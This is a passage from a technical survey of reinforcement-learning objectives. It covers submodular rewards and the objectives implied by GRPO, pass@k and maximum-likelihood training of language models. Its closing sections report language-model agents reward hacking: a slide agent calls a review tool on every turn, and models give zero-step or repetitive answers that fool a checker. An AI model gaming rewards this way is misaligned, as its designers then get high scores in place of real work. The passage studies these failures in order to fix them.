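where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and L measures how quickly f can change. With 10 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and δ = 0.1, guaranteeing a difference of about 0.1L takes roughly 61,000 runs. Real gaps can be much smaller, since the bound has to cover the worst case.

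With discounting, the gap can remain even if each run lasts forever, because the early steps always count the most. If the designer cares only about the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, and the environment has no separate regions where the agent could get stuck, every run eventually has the same shares and the gap disappears. When the researchers added a little noise to their examples so that the agent could always move between any two states, the gap vanished for long-run averages but not for discounted ones.

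Mutti and colleagues used very small environments to compare policies trained for a single run with policies trained for average behaviour. In a six-step exploration task with three states, the single-run policy was deterministic and used its memory of where it had been to visit the states equally often in every run. The average-behaviour policy chose randomly in all three states, so some of its runs were uneven. In a 12-step imitation task, the single-run policy always matched the expert's shares of one third and two thirds, while the average-behaviour policy sometimes missed them.

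### Training for a single run

A single-run objective averages the scores of separate runs, so it belongs with the inner objectives. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the single-run objective includes expected utilities of the return as a special case. State augmentation therefore works here too. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) extends the state with a running count of the agent's discounted visits and applies the designer's function once, at the end of the run. A deterministic policy is enough in this larger problem.

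The problem is hard because the number of possible counts grows very quickly with the length of the run. The researchers prove that it is NP-hard even for a smooth, convex cost. In their proof, an agent passes a series of numbers and decides whether to add each one to a sum. Its cost is the squared distance between the sum and a target, so checking whether the cost can be 0 means solving the subset sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

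They avoid computing a full policy by planning only from the agent's current situation. Before each action, a tree search simulates possible futures 4,000 times and picks the most promising action. The costs below are averages over ten runs, and lower is better:

| Task | Random policy | Best policy for average behaviour | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore Frozen Lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | **0.40** |
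| Explore a hill with a weak car | 0.72 | 0.70 | **0.61** |
| Imitate an expert on Frozen Lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | **0.02** |
| Imitate an expert taxi driver | 0.08 | **0.05** | **0.05** |
| Minimize the largest of three costs | 1.23 | 1.17 | **1.07** |

In the exploration tasks on Frozen Lake and the hill, the best policy for average behaviour was only slightly better than random moves. But the tree search needs a simulator, and the table of visit counts becomes impractical when there are many states.

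### Rewards that shrink with repetition

Single-run goals are easier to handle if they have more structure, such as diminishing returns. When a drone surveys wildlife, its first photograph of an area adds a lot of information and the next adds little. A score is submodular if adding a state to a list of visits never helps more than adding it to a shorter list contained in that list.

In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) train agents on such scores with a policy gradient method called SubPO. It rewards the agent for the marginal gain of each step, such as the newly photographed area. Over a run, these rewards add up to the final score, as in the method of Nägele and colleagues. The agent can remember its past visits, but in the simplest version it doesn't.

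Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score in every environment, even if the environments are deterministic. A guarantee is possible if returns don't diminish too much. The curvature, c, is the largest fraction of its value that a state can lose because of other visits. SubPO achieves at least 1 − c of the best possible score when it stores the policy as a table. For example, if every state keeps at least 70% of its value regardless of other visits, c is at most 0.3 and the agent gets at least 70% of the best score.

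An agent that ignores diminishing returns has the same guarantee as SubPO, so the guarantee doesn't explain why SubPO works well. In the example, the true score of any run is between 70% and 100% of the sum of its sites' separate values. An agent that maximizes this sum therefore gets at least 70% of the best true score. If a repeat visit earns nothing, c is 1 and the guarantee for both agents falls to 0% of the best score.

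The difference was larger in the experiments. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests, the drone trained with ordinary rewards stayed over one dense area, while the one trained with SubPO covered several. SubPO also trained a simulated car to drive around a track with 13 turns by rewarding it for each new patch of track it saw. With ordinary rewards, the car stopped near the start and collected the same reward repeatedly. This baseline is weak because it gives the full reward for every repeat, and Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods could train the car with other rewards.

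In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, the version of SubPO without memory explored mainly one room, while the version with memory learned to visit both. A policy without memory could have visited both too, because the time step was part of the state and nothing was random, but training didn't find such a policy.

### States that help each other

*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) also allows states to be worth more together than separately, like atoms that form a useful molecule. Its method replaces the score of a run with a temporary additive reward, finds the best run for that reward and repeats.

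Suppose a drone can visit two of three sites. It sees areas 1, 2 and 3 from X, areas 2, 3 and 4 from Y, and areas 5 and 6 from Z. An agent that adds up the number of areas seen from each site visits X and Y, for a total of 6, but sees only four different areas. The method takes this run and rewards each site for the number of areas it adds to those seen from the sites before it, which gives 3 for X, 1 for Y and 2 for Z. The best run under these rewards is X and Z, from which the drone sees five areas.

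The temporary rewards give the exact score of the current run and never overestimate the score of any other. A run that scores higher than the current one under them is therefore better, so in a deterministic environment the score never falls from one round to the next. The method can still stop improving before it finds the best run. In a random environment, it averages the temporary rewards over many sampled runs, and a round can make the policy worse.

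Guarantees are weaker when visiting one state can increase the value of visiting another. Let k be the largest fraction of a state's full value that is missing when the agent visits it alone. After one round, the policy's shortfall is at most (2k − k²)/(1 − k) of the best score. This bound is 45% for k = 0.2 and exceeds 100% above k ≈ 0.38, where it no longer guarantees anything.

De Santi and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 400 states. In all three tasks, it clearly beat an agent that added up separate values. When the agent had to choose where to take measurements, the method came close to the best possible policy with memory and performed about as well as SubPO. The method had the advantage of being given the environment's transition probabilities and rewards in advance.

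Diminishing returns also cause a problem when several agents work together. If two drones photograph the same site at the same time, the second photograph adds nothing, so the guarantee of 1 − c can be zero even if later visits earn their full value. According to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026), no earlier work had an efficient algorithm with a curvature guarantee for several agents whose random movements limit where they can go next.

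## Which objectives do language-model training methods optimise?

When engineers train a language model on maths or programming problems, they usually give each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because of a step that their designers added to reduce noise, several popular algorithms maximise a non-linear function of the model's success rate on each problem, rather than its average success rate.

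### Right-or-wrong rewards

In this kind of training, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The run ends when the response is complete. A program then compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on the generated code. A faulty checker can pass wrong responses, but we assume for now that the checker is accurate.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The algorithm picks a prompt x, samples M responses y₁, …, y_M, checks them and gives each one a weight Zᵢ. It then updates the model's parameters θ:

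θ ← θ + η · (1/M) Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x).

A positive weight makes a response more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely.

### The objective hidden in the weights

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the choice of weights determines the objective. Suppose a correct response gets the weight b and a wrong one gets a. The probabilities of all correct responses add up to p, and those of all wrong responses add up to 1 − p, so the average update is

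b∇p + a∇(1 − p) = (b − a)∇p.

If b is larger than a, the average update on a single prompt therefore points in the direction that raises p fastest, and the weights affect only its size. In practice, a and b often depend on how many of the other responses are correct, so let w(p) be the average of b − a. An objective h(p) has the gradient h′(p)∇p, so the algorithm maximizes the average over prompts of the function h whose slope is w. Like the temporary reward in the previous section, this slope is the current value of a correct response to the prompt.

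REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. The slope is always 1, so the objective is p itself. Many versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the other responses, to reduce noise. This lowers a and b by the same amount, so the objective doesn't change.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong responses and averages the updates from the correct ones. If the algorithm keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct responses, the average update is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p, where p is the probability that a sampled response is correct.

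Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so b − a is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

| Method | Objective | Weight | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
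|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate can rescale the whole row. Rejection sampling gives a prompt with p = 0.1 nine times as much weight as one with p = 0.9. GRPO gives these two prompts equal weight and gives less to a prompt that the model solves half the time.

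The GRPO row assumes a large group. With eight responses per prompt, the weights are 2.33, 1.86 and 2.33. With two, if exactly one is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 1 and the wrong one a weight of −1. Otherwise, both get 0. Its slope is then 1 for every p, so its objective is the same as REINFORCE's.

The size of the update also depends on ∇p, which tends to be small when nearly all responses are wrong. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) writes each update as a multiple of the difference between the average gradients for correct and wrong responses. The multiple is p(1 − p) for REINFORCE with a baseline and √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. At p = 0.01, these are about 0.01 and 0.1, so GRPO's update is about ten times as large. When the objective is log p, the multiple is 1 − p, which is 0.99 at the same p.

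A designer can also start with an objective and work out the weights. Davis and Recht suggest setting b − a to h′(s/(M − 1)), where s is the number of correct responses among the other M − 1. The resulting objective approximates any smooth h when M is large. Thrampoulidis and colleagues similarly multiply GRPO's weights by h′(p)√(p(1 − p)), with p estimated from the group.

They also use the idea to interpret a technique from the training of the language model Kimi 1.5, in which problems the model tends to fail are sampled more often. This effectively multiplies GRPO's update by 1 − p, which changes the objective to arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it rewards the model for not becoming too certain of one kind of answer.

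### Maximum likelihood

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. Tajwar and colleagues argue for log p in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Engineers normally train an image classifier to maximize the log-probability of the correct label, which is called maximum likelihood. A reasoning model also has some probability of producing the correct answer, but engineers can't calculate it directly because the model could reach that answer through a huge number of texts.

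The two objectives are related by the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − p)ʲ is the chance that j independent attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@j. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first of these terms.

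To include more terms, Tajwar and colleagues add up the updates from the correct responses and divide by the number of correct responses instead of the number sampled. With N responses, the result is an unbiased estimate of the first N terms of the gradient, and the weight is

w(p) = [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p.

Sampling more responses here brings the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise, whereas with REINFORCE it only reduces noise. The approximation can still be poor for very hard prompts. At p = 0.001, the weight under log p is 1,000, but the weight under the approximation with 16 responses is only about 16.

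The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Tajwar and colleagues first tested the method on image classification, where they could compare it with exact maximum likelihood. With enough samples per image, it learned almost as well as the exact method, while REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial success rate.

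One test used a million different mazes to train a small model. With 4 responses per maze, the new method beat REINFORCE with a baseline using 128. Another test used up to 50 passes through a fixed set of school maths problems. GRPO and REINFORCE reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. The new method improved more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and kept improving.

The largest models had 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 50,000 maths problems. On four benchmarks, the new method matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. In seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations, it also had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct responses, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. These models are small by current standards, but the advantage appeared in very different tasks, and the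 only intended difference between the methods was the objective.

### Training on pass@k

For a single prompt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so its slope is

w(p) = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

The factor (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case where one more correct response makes a difference. At k = 8, the weight is about 3.8 for p = 0.1, 0.06 for p = 0.5 and 0.0000008 for p = 0.9. A model that already solves a problem nine times out of ten almost never fails all eight attempts, so improving further on that problem barely raises pass@8. Compared with ordinary training, pass@8 gives more weight to prompts with p below about 0.26 and less to all others.

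The simplest way to train on pass@k is to sample groups of k responses and reward every response in a group if at least one is correct. The resulting gradient is correct on average but very noisy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call the problem hitchhiking, because wrong responses are rewarded whenever they share a group with a correct one. In their experiments, this method did worse as k rose from 2 to 8.

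Their method, RSPO, samples n responses, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. Each correct response gets the weight

k · C(n − c, k − 1)/C(n − 1, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and wrong responses get 0. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k − 1 other responses that contain no correct one. It is an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, because the response that receives the weight plays no part in the estimate. Putting c/n in place of p in the formula would be biased, because it uses that response twice.

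For example, with 16 responses and k = 8, a single correct response gets a weight of 8. If four are correct, each gets 0.98. If ten or more are correct, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A similar formula, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k for evaluation when c of n responses are correct.

RSPO beat the simple method on five maths benchmarks, and it tended to do best at a given pass@k when trained with the same k. The researchers recommend sampling at least 2k responses per prompt. With only k responses, a correct response gets a weight of k if it is the only correct one and 0 otherwise, which makes the estimate crude.

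### Max@k and noisy gradients

Max@k, the expected best score among k attempts, extends this to rewards other than 0 and 1. A response matters only if it beats the best of the other k − 1, so its weight is k times its average improvement over their best score.

Suppose k = 2 and three responses score 2, 5 and 9. The 9 improves on the 2 by 7 and on the 5 by 4, an average of 5.5. The 5 improves on the 2 by 3 but not on the 9, which counts as 0, so its average is 1.5. The 2 improves on neither and gets 0. PKPO, an earlier method by Walder and Karkhanis, uses improvements of this kind.

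Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that these weights are never negative. The method therefore makes almost every sampled response more likely, including mediocre ones, which adds noise. The usual remedy, subtracting the average weight of the other responses from each response's weight, would bias the gradient here, because the other weights were calculated partly by comparison with that response.

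The researchers instead subtract a baseline that leaves the response out of every comparison. The result is the average maximum over sets of k responses that include it, minus the average maximum over sets that don't:

| Score | Average maximum of pairs with it | Maximum of the pair without it | New weight | Old weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |

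The new weights always add up to zero, and the gradient is still unbiased. The method needs at least k + 1 responses, since it leaves one out. In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, it reduced an approximate measure of the gradient's variance by 77.4% compared with PKPO. Its average pass@256 over five maths benchmarks was 2.4% higher than PKPO's for that model and 5.2% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

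Takashiro and colleagues also show that several other published methods use the same weights up to a scale factor, despite having different derivations. Researchers disagree about whether negative weights are useful. The RSPO paper describes their absence as an advantage, because lowering a response's probability can destabilise training. The comparison with PKPO is better evidence because it mainly changes the baseline, and it favours weights that sum to zero.

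### Risk-seeking training

Pass@k gives a prompt almost no weight once the model solves it fairly often, which can limit improvement in pass@1. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder alternative, the exponential utility from an earlier section with a positive, risk-seeking λ. As λ grows, the score moves from the average reward towards the maximum. For right-or-wrong rewards and λ = 2, prompts with success rates p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 1.95, 0.76 and 0.47. Hard prompts therefore count about four times as much as easy ones, but easy ones still contribute to training.

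The first test used a problem with 100 possible actions, where the agent started out strongly preferring an action worth 0.6 although another was worth 1. Agents switched to the better action only when λ was 4 or more, and very large values of λ slowed learning.

They then compared methods on language models. The following results are averages over six maths benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the two pass@k methods come from earlier work by other groups:

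| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Pass@k, Mahdavi and colleagues | 26.2 | **51.0** |
| Pass@k, Chen and colleagues | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Exponential utility | **28.6** | 48.3 |

The pass@k methods gained most at pass@32 and slightly reduced pass@1, while exponential utility improved both. On a smaller model, exponential utility left pass@1 almost unchanged and raised pass@32 from 37.5% to 42.0%.

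In Jiang and colleagues' problem-by-problem comparison with GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems but made a few more mistakes on easy ones. About 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved, while 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, and 1% went the other way. With hundreds of attempts, two of the five models still did no better than they had before training.

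### Why pass@1 can fall

Training on either pass@k or pass@1 can lower the other, even though the two rise and fall together on any single prompt. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain that this conflict arises because all prompts share the same model parameters.

Suppose a small parameter change raises the success probability p from 0.9 to 0.93 on an easy prompt and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.09 on a hard one. Average pass@1 over the two prompts rises by 0.01, so ordinary training makes the change. Pass@8 barely rises on the easy prompt and falls by about 0.038 on the hard one, so its average falls by about 0.019. Training on pass@8 therefore makes the opposite change, which lowers average pass@1 by 0.01.

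Let a prompt's agreement be the dot product of its gradient ∇p with the average of ∇p over all prompts. Agreement is positive if a small step that helps the prompt also raises average pass@1. Barakat and colleagues prove that the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in conflicting directions exactly when the average over prompts of pass@k weight times agreement is negative. This can happen only if pass@k gives enough weight to prompts with negative agreement. If hard and easy prompts benefit from the same changes, training on pass@k doesn't create this conflict.

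Barakat and colleagues tested this by measuring agreement on maths problems with two existing reasoning models. Hard problems tended to have negative agreement and easy ones positive agreement, and the pass@k weights were enough to make the gradients conflict. However, the test included only very easy and very hard problems, which makes a conflict more likely than in an ordinary training set.

Their training experiment used a more ordinary set of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on pass@8 for 500 steps, with 2,000 randomly chosen problems in each of five runs, and tested it on 500 others:

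| Step | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07 | 83.80 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 69.19 | 85.01 | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.67 | 85.45 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of 0.49. The cosine between the two gradients is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they conflict. It turned negative by step 125 and ended lower still, as the theory predicts. This model had already received specialised maths training, so it had less to gain than the models in Jiang and colleagues' table, where pass@1 rose a great deal under every objective.

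### Do all these objectives have the same optimum?

Davis and Recht argue that the choice between these objectives matters less than it seems. Every h in this family increases with p, so a model that always answers every prompt correctly maximizes every one of these objectives. If the model is expressive enough to do this and training finds the best solution, the choice of h affects only the path that training takes. They compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually give similar results with enough data.

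This is compatible with the experiment by Barakat and colleagues. In the example with two prompts, the small change had to lower performance on one of them, and the weights determined which. A model with more capacity or more training might improve on both. Real training stops long before every p reaches 1, and until then the objective determines which prompts improve first.

The shared optimum also disappears if the designer penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses is from the original one. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, calculate the best policy for pass@k with this penalty. If the original success probability is p₀, the best new one, p\*, satisfies

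k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹ = β log [p\*(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p\*))].

The left side is the pass@k weight and the right side is the marginal cost of moving further from the original model. With β = 0.5, the solutions are:

| Original success probability | Best for pass@1 | Best for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Training on pass@1 makes the model almost perfect on the easy prompt and leaves the hard one mostly unsolved. Training on pass@4 hardly changes the model's success rate on the easy prompt but improves it much more on the hard one. The pass@1 result is an example of sharpening, where training concentrates probability on solutions that the model could already find easily. Sharpening raises pass@1 but often reduces the range of problems that the model can solve given many attempts.

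The same equation leads to a training method that takes less compute because it doesn't need k responses per prompt at every step. For each prompt, the best policy for pass@k is also the best policy for ordinary single-attempt training if a correct response earns k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹ instead of 1. In the example with k = 4, a correct response would earn 1.73 on the hard prompt and 0.004 on the easy one. The designer estimates p₀ once, before training, from the original model's responses, then solves for p\* and rescales the rewards.

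Matrenok and colleagues tested this method with one new response per prompt. On hard maths problems, its validation results were similar to those of PKPO, which needed at least k responses per prompt, and the initial estimates added at most 5% to training time. On a 2026 maths competition held after both test models were released, training with k = 2 or 4 usually improved pass@1 less than ordinary training did, but gave better results when the models had many attempts. They found the same pattern in programming tasks with partial credit, using a version for max@k that scores each response by how it ranks among the original model's responses.

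### Answers that the model can't know

The argument for a shared optimum also assumes that the model can learn the right answer to every prompt. Suppose it has to predict rain on days that look identical to it, and it rains on 70% of them. No model can be right every time, so the objectives now favour different behaviour:

| Objective | Best probability of answering "rain" |
|---|---|
| p | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1 |
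| log p | 0.7 |
| Pass@2 | 0.7 |
| Pass@8 | 0.53 |

Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by giving their true probabilities. The logarithmic score is proper, so a model trained on log p answers "rain" as often as it rains. A designer could then use the model's response frequencies as a forecast. REINFORCE and GRPO push the model towards giving the more common answer every time, which discards the frequency information.

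Optimising the proper score makes a single sampled answer less likely to be right. If it rains on 70% of days, a model that says "rain" 70% of the time is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of days, while one that always says "rain" is right on 70%. With two independent attempts per day, the first model gives the right answer at least once on 79% of days, and the second still on only 70%.

Pass@2 is proper here only because there are two possible answers. If three answers are correct 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model maximises pass@2 by giving them with probabilities of about 61%, 35% and 3%. In the rain example, the probabilities that maximise pass@k for larger k are more even than the true ones, because a second correct answer in the same set of attempts adds nothing to the score.

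### Problems the model never solves

All these methods reweight correct responses, so they need some correct responses in the sample. Suppose p is 0.0001 and the algorithm samples eight responses. More than 99.9% of the time, all eight are wrong. Under GRPO, every reward then equals the group's average, so every weight is 0. Under pass@8 or log p, a correct response would have a large weight, but the sample contains no correct responses.

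*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. The model solved no more of them when trained on pass@k than with ordinary training. Raising k reduced both the share of problems it could solve and its average reward. *POPE* suggests that pass@k also shrinks the difference in reward between correct and wrong responses, so the model learns less from its few successes.

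Adding easier problems to the training set didn't help either. The model improved quickly on the easy problems, but its progress on the hard ones levelled off sooner than when it trained on them alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training favours problems that already produce rewards and so slows progress on the others. Barakat and colleagues describe the reverse, in which giving hard prompts extra weight worsens performance on easy ones. Both effects occur because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

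Qu and colleagues solved this by changing the prompts instead of the objective. For each hard problem, they looked for the shortest opening section of a written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They trained the model on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings. They never trained it to imitate the written solutions, only to continue from them. The model learned to solve more of the hard problems without help. On new competition problems, it reached up to 58% at pass@1 and 83% at pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% before training.

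## Does the objective change how a flawed reward is exploited?

The previous section assumed an accurate checker. Real rewards contain errors, and agents tend to learn to exploit them during training. The result is reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward as written but fails to do what the designer wanted. Changing the objective changes which errors an agent can exploit, though it doesn't correct them.

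### A different weakness for each objective

Suppose an agent in a game earns 10 for finishing a course and 1 for each coin, and the coins reappear. If the objective is the sum of rewards, an agent that circles back for 20 coins and never finishes scores 20, twice as much as one that goes straight to the finish. If the objective is the maximum reward, finishing scores 10 and collecting coins scores only 1, but a single faulty reading can determine the score. If a sensor wrongly reports a reward of 50 on 1% of steps, an agent that wanders for 100 steps gets at least one such report 63% of the time.

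One falsely high reading can't raise the minimum reward over a long run. Extra steps can't raise it either, so the safest plan is often to do very little, as the hopping robot did when it kept its joints still.

Averaging the step rewards encourages padding. If a solution has three correct steps worth 1 and a wrong step worth 0, its average is 0.75. Splitting each correct step into three raises the average to 0.9, while the minimum stays at 0.

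| Objective | Behaviour that a flawed reward can encourage |
|---|---|
| Sum | Repeating a step that earns a little |
| Average | Padding the run with easy steps |
| Maximum | Trying many things until one gets too high a score |
| Minimum | Stopping before anything can go wrong |
| Best of k | Varying the answers until a wrong one passes |

Agents built on language models have repeated steps in this way. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent whose task was to make slides instead called a review tool on all 35 of its turns and made none. The tool always reported success, and each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01. The paper also attributes the behavior to the lack of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

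A reward for useful intermediate steps can have a similar effect. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned extra reward for steps such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. The researchers reduced the problem by lowering the weight of the extra reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. With this change, the agent scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on final results.

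*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, warns that rewarding each passed test can encourage ever longer runs. It also warns against dividing rewards by the highest one in the batch. If three runs pass 5, 8 and 10 tests, their rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Adding a run that passes 100 tests cuts them to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1, although the three runs haven't changed. Dividing by a fixed number avoids this.

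### False passes in best-of-k training

Suppose a checker passes each wrong answer with 5% probability, independently. A model that can't solve a problem then has a 5% chance of passing with one attempt and a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of passing at least once in eight.

The effect on training can be worse, because pass@k gives most of its weight to hard problems. Consider one hard problem and one easy one:

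| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 1% | 90% |
| Rate of passing the checker | 5.95% | 90.5% |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weight of a passing answer under pass@8 | 5.2 | 0.0000006 |

Ordinary training gives every passing answer the same weight, so wrong answers get about 6% of the total weight. Under pass@8, nearly all the weight goes to the hard problem, so wrong answers get 83%. Under log p, they get 42%. Training on pass@k therefore requires a more accurate checker than training on the average success rate.

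### Turning a sum into a minimum

The most direct comparison of a sum with a minimum concerns process reward models, neural networks that score each step of a language model's reasoning. They give more frequent feedback than a check of the final answer and work on problems with no known answer. When engineers use one to choose between finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can invalidate the rest. But reinforcement learning normally adds up the scores.

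In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argue that this mismatch is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, maximises the expected minimum instead. It needs no new Bellman equation, because it transforms the scores r₁, …, rₙ before an ordinary algorithm adds them up:

rᵢ\* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The factor that multiplies rᵢ is a softmax weight. The weights add up to 1, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature T approaches 0, the weight on the lowest score approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the sum of the new rewards approaches the minimum of the old ones. PURE uses T = 0.1, which closely approximates the minimum when one score is clearly the lowest.

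Here is how it works for a solution with a sensible plan, a wrong calculation and a well-written conclusion:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | New reward | New sum from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Calculation | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Conclusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without a baseline, summation makes the plan more likely even though the solution is wrong. A model can exploit this by writing plans and never attempting a calculation. With the transformed rewards, both the plan and the calculation become less likely. The returns also stay within the range of a single score, whereas a sum can grow with the number of steps.

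PURE doesn't follow the exact policy gradient of the minimum, though. A policy gradient can leave out the rewards before an action only if the action can't affect them. In PURE it can, because the new reward for an early step depends on later scores. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the second scores either 0.9 or 0.2. The minimum is 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the 0.9 is better. But as T approaches 0, the second step's return approaches 0 if it scores 0.9 and 0.2 if it scores 0.2, so the update favours the worse step.

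This error doesn't arise if bad steps have negative scores, as in the example Cheng and colleagues give from their own training. It therefore probably matters most when every step looks correct. Giving every step the whole run's minimum would be exact but noisier.

### Results with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as correct or incorrect. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 maths problems. One version used only step scores and another used only verifiable rewards, which compare the final answer with a known one. A mixed version used step scores throughout and added verifiable rewards for about 10% of the problems. These are the average percentages over five maths benchmarks:

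| Base model | Before training | Step scores, minimum | Verifiable rewards | Mixed, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | **47.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | **53.3** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | **43.3** |

Training on the minimum step score worked about as well as training on verifiable rewards. On one benchmark, versions with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

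The mixed version had the highest average for every model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, nearly all of its lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions each scored 60%. Over the remaining four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0%, against 45.4% for step scores and 45.3% for verifiable rewards. The table reports the best checkpoint from each run, so it wouldn't show a later collapse in training.

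Training with summation collapsed at step 25, both with step scores alone and with the mixed rewards, while training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. By step 80, the average benchmark score with summation had fallen to about 30%, below the model's 39.5% before training.

### The hacks that remained

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their models exploited the step scores. One, thinking without solving the problem, came from summing the scores, as in the example of the plan.

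The choice of baseline led the model to put its whole solution into one very long step. One version of the algorithm subtracted an average reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1 in total, while a one-step solution loses 0.1. The researchers fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, so the number of steps no longer mattered.

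Even with the minimum as the objective, the model still produced zero-step answers, which were either irrelevant text such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it can get a high score. Zero-step answers appeared in every experiment that relied on step scores alone, starting at training step 270 in the example that Cheng and colleagues plot. Adding verifiable rewards for 10% of the problems prevented them.

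Verifiable rewards can fail too. In a separate run with doubled step scores, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that the checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving obviously repetitive responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

### Reruns and contrary results

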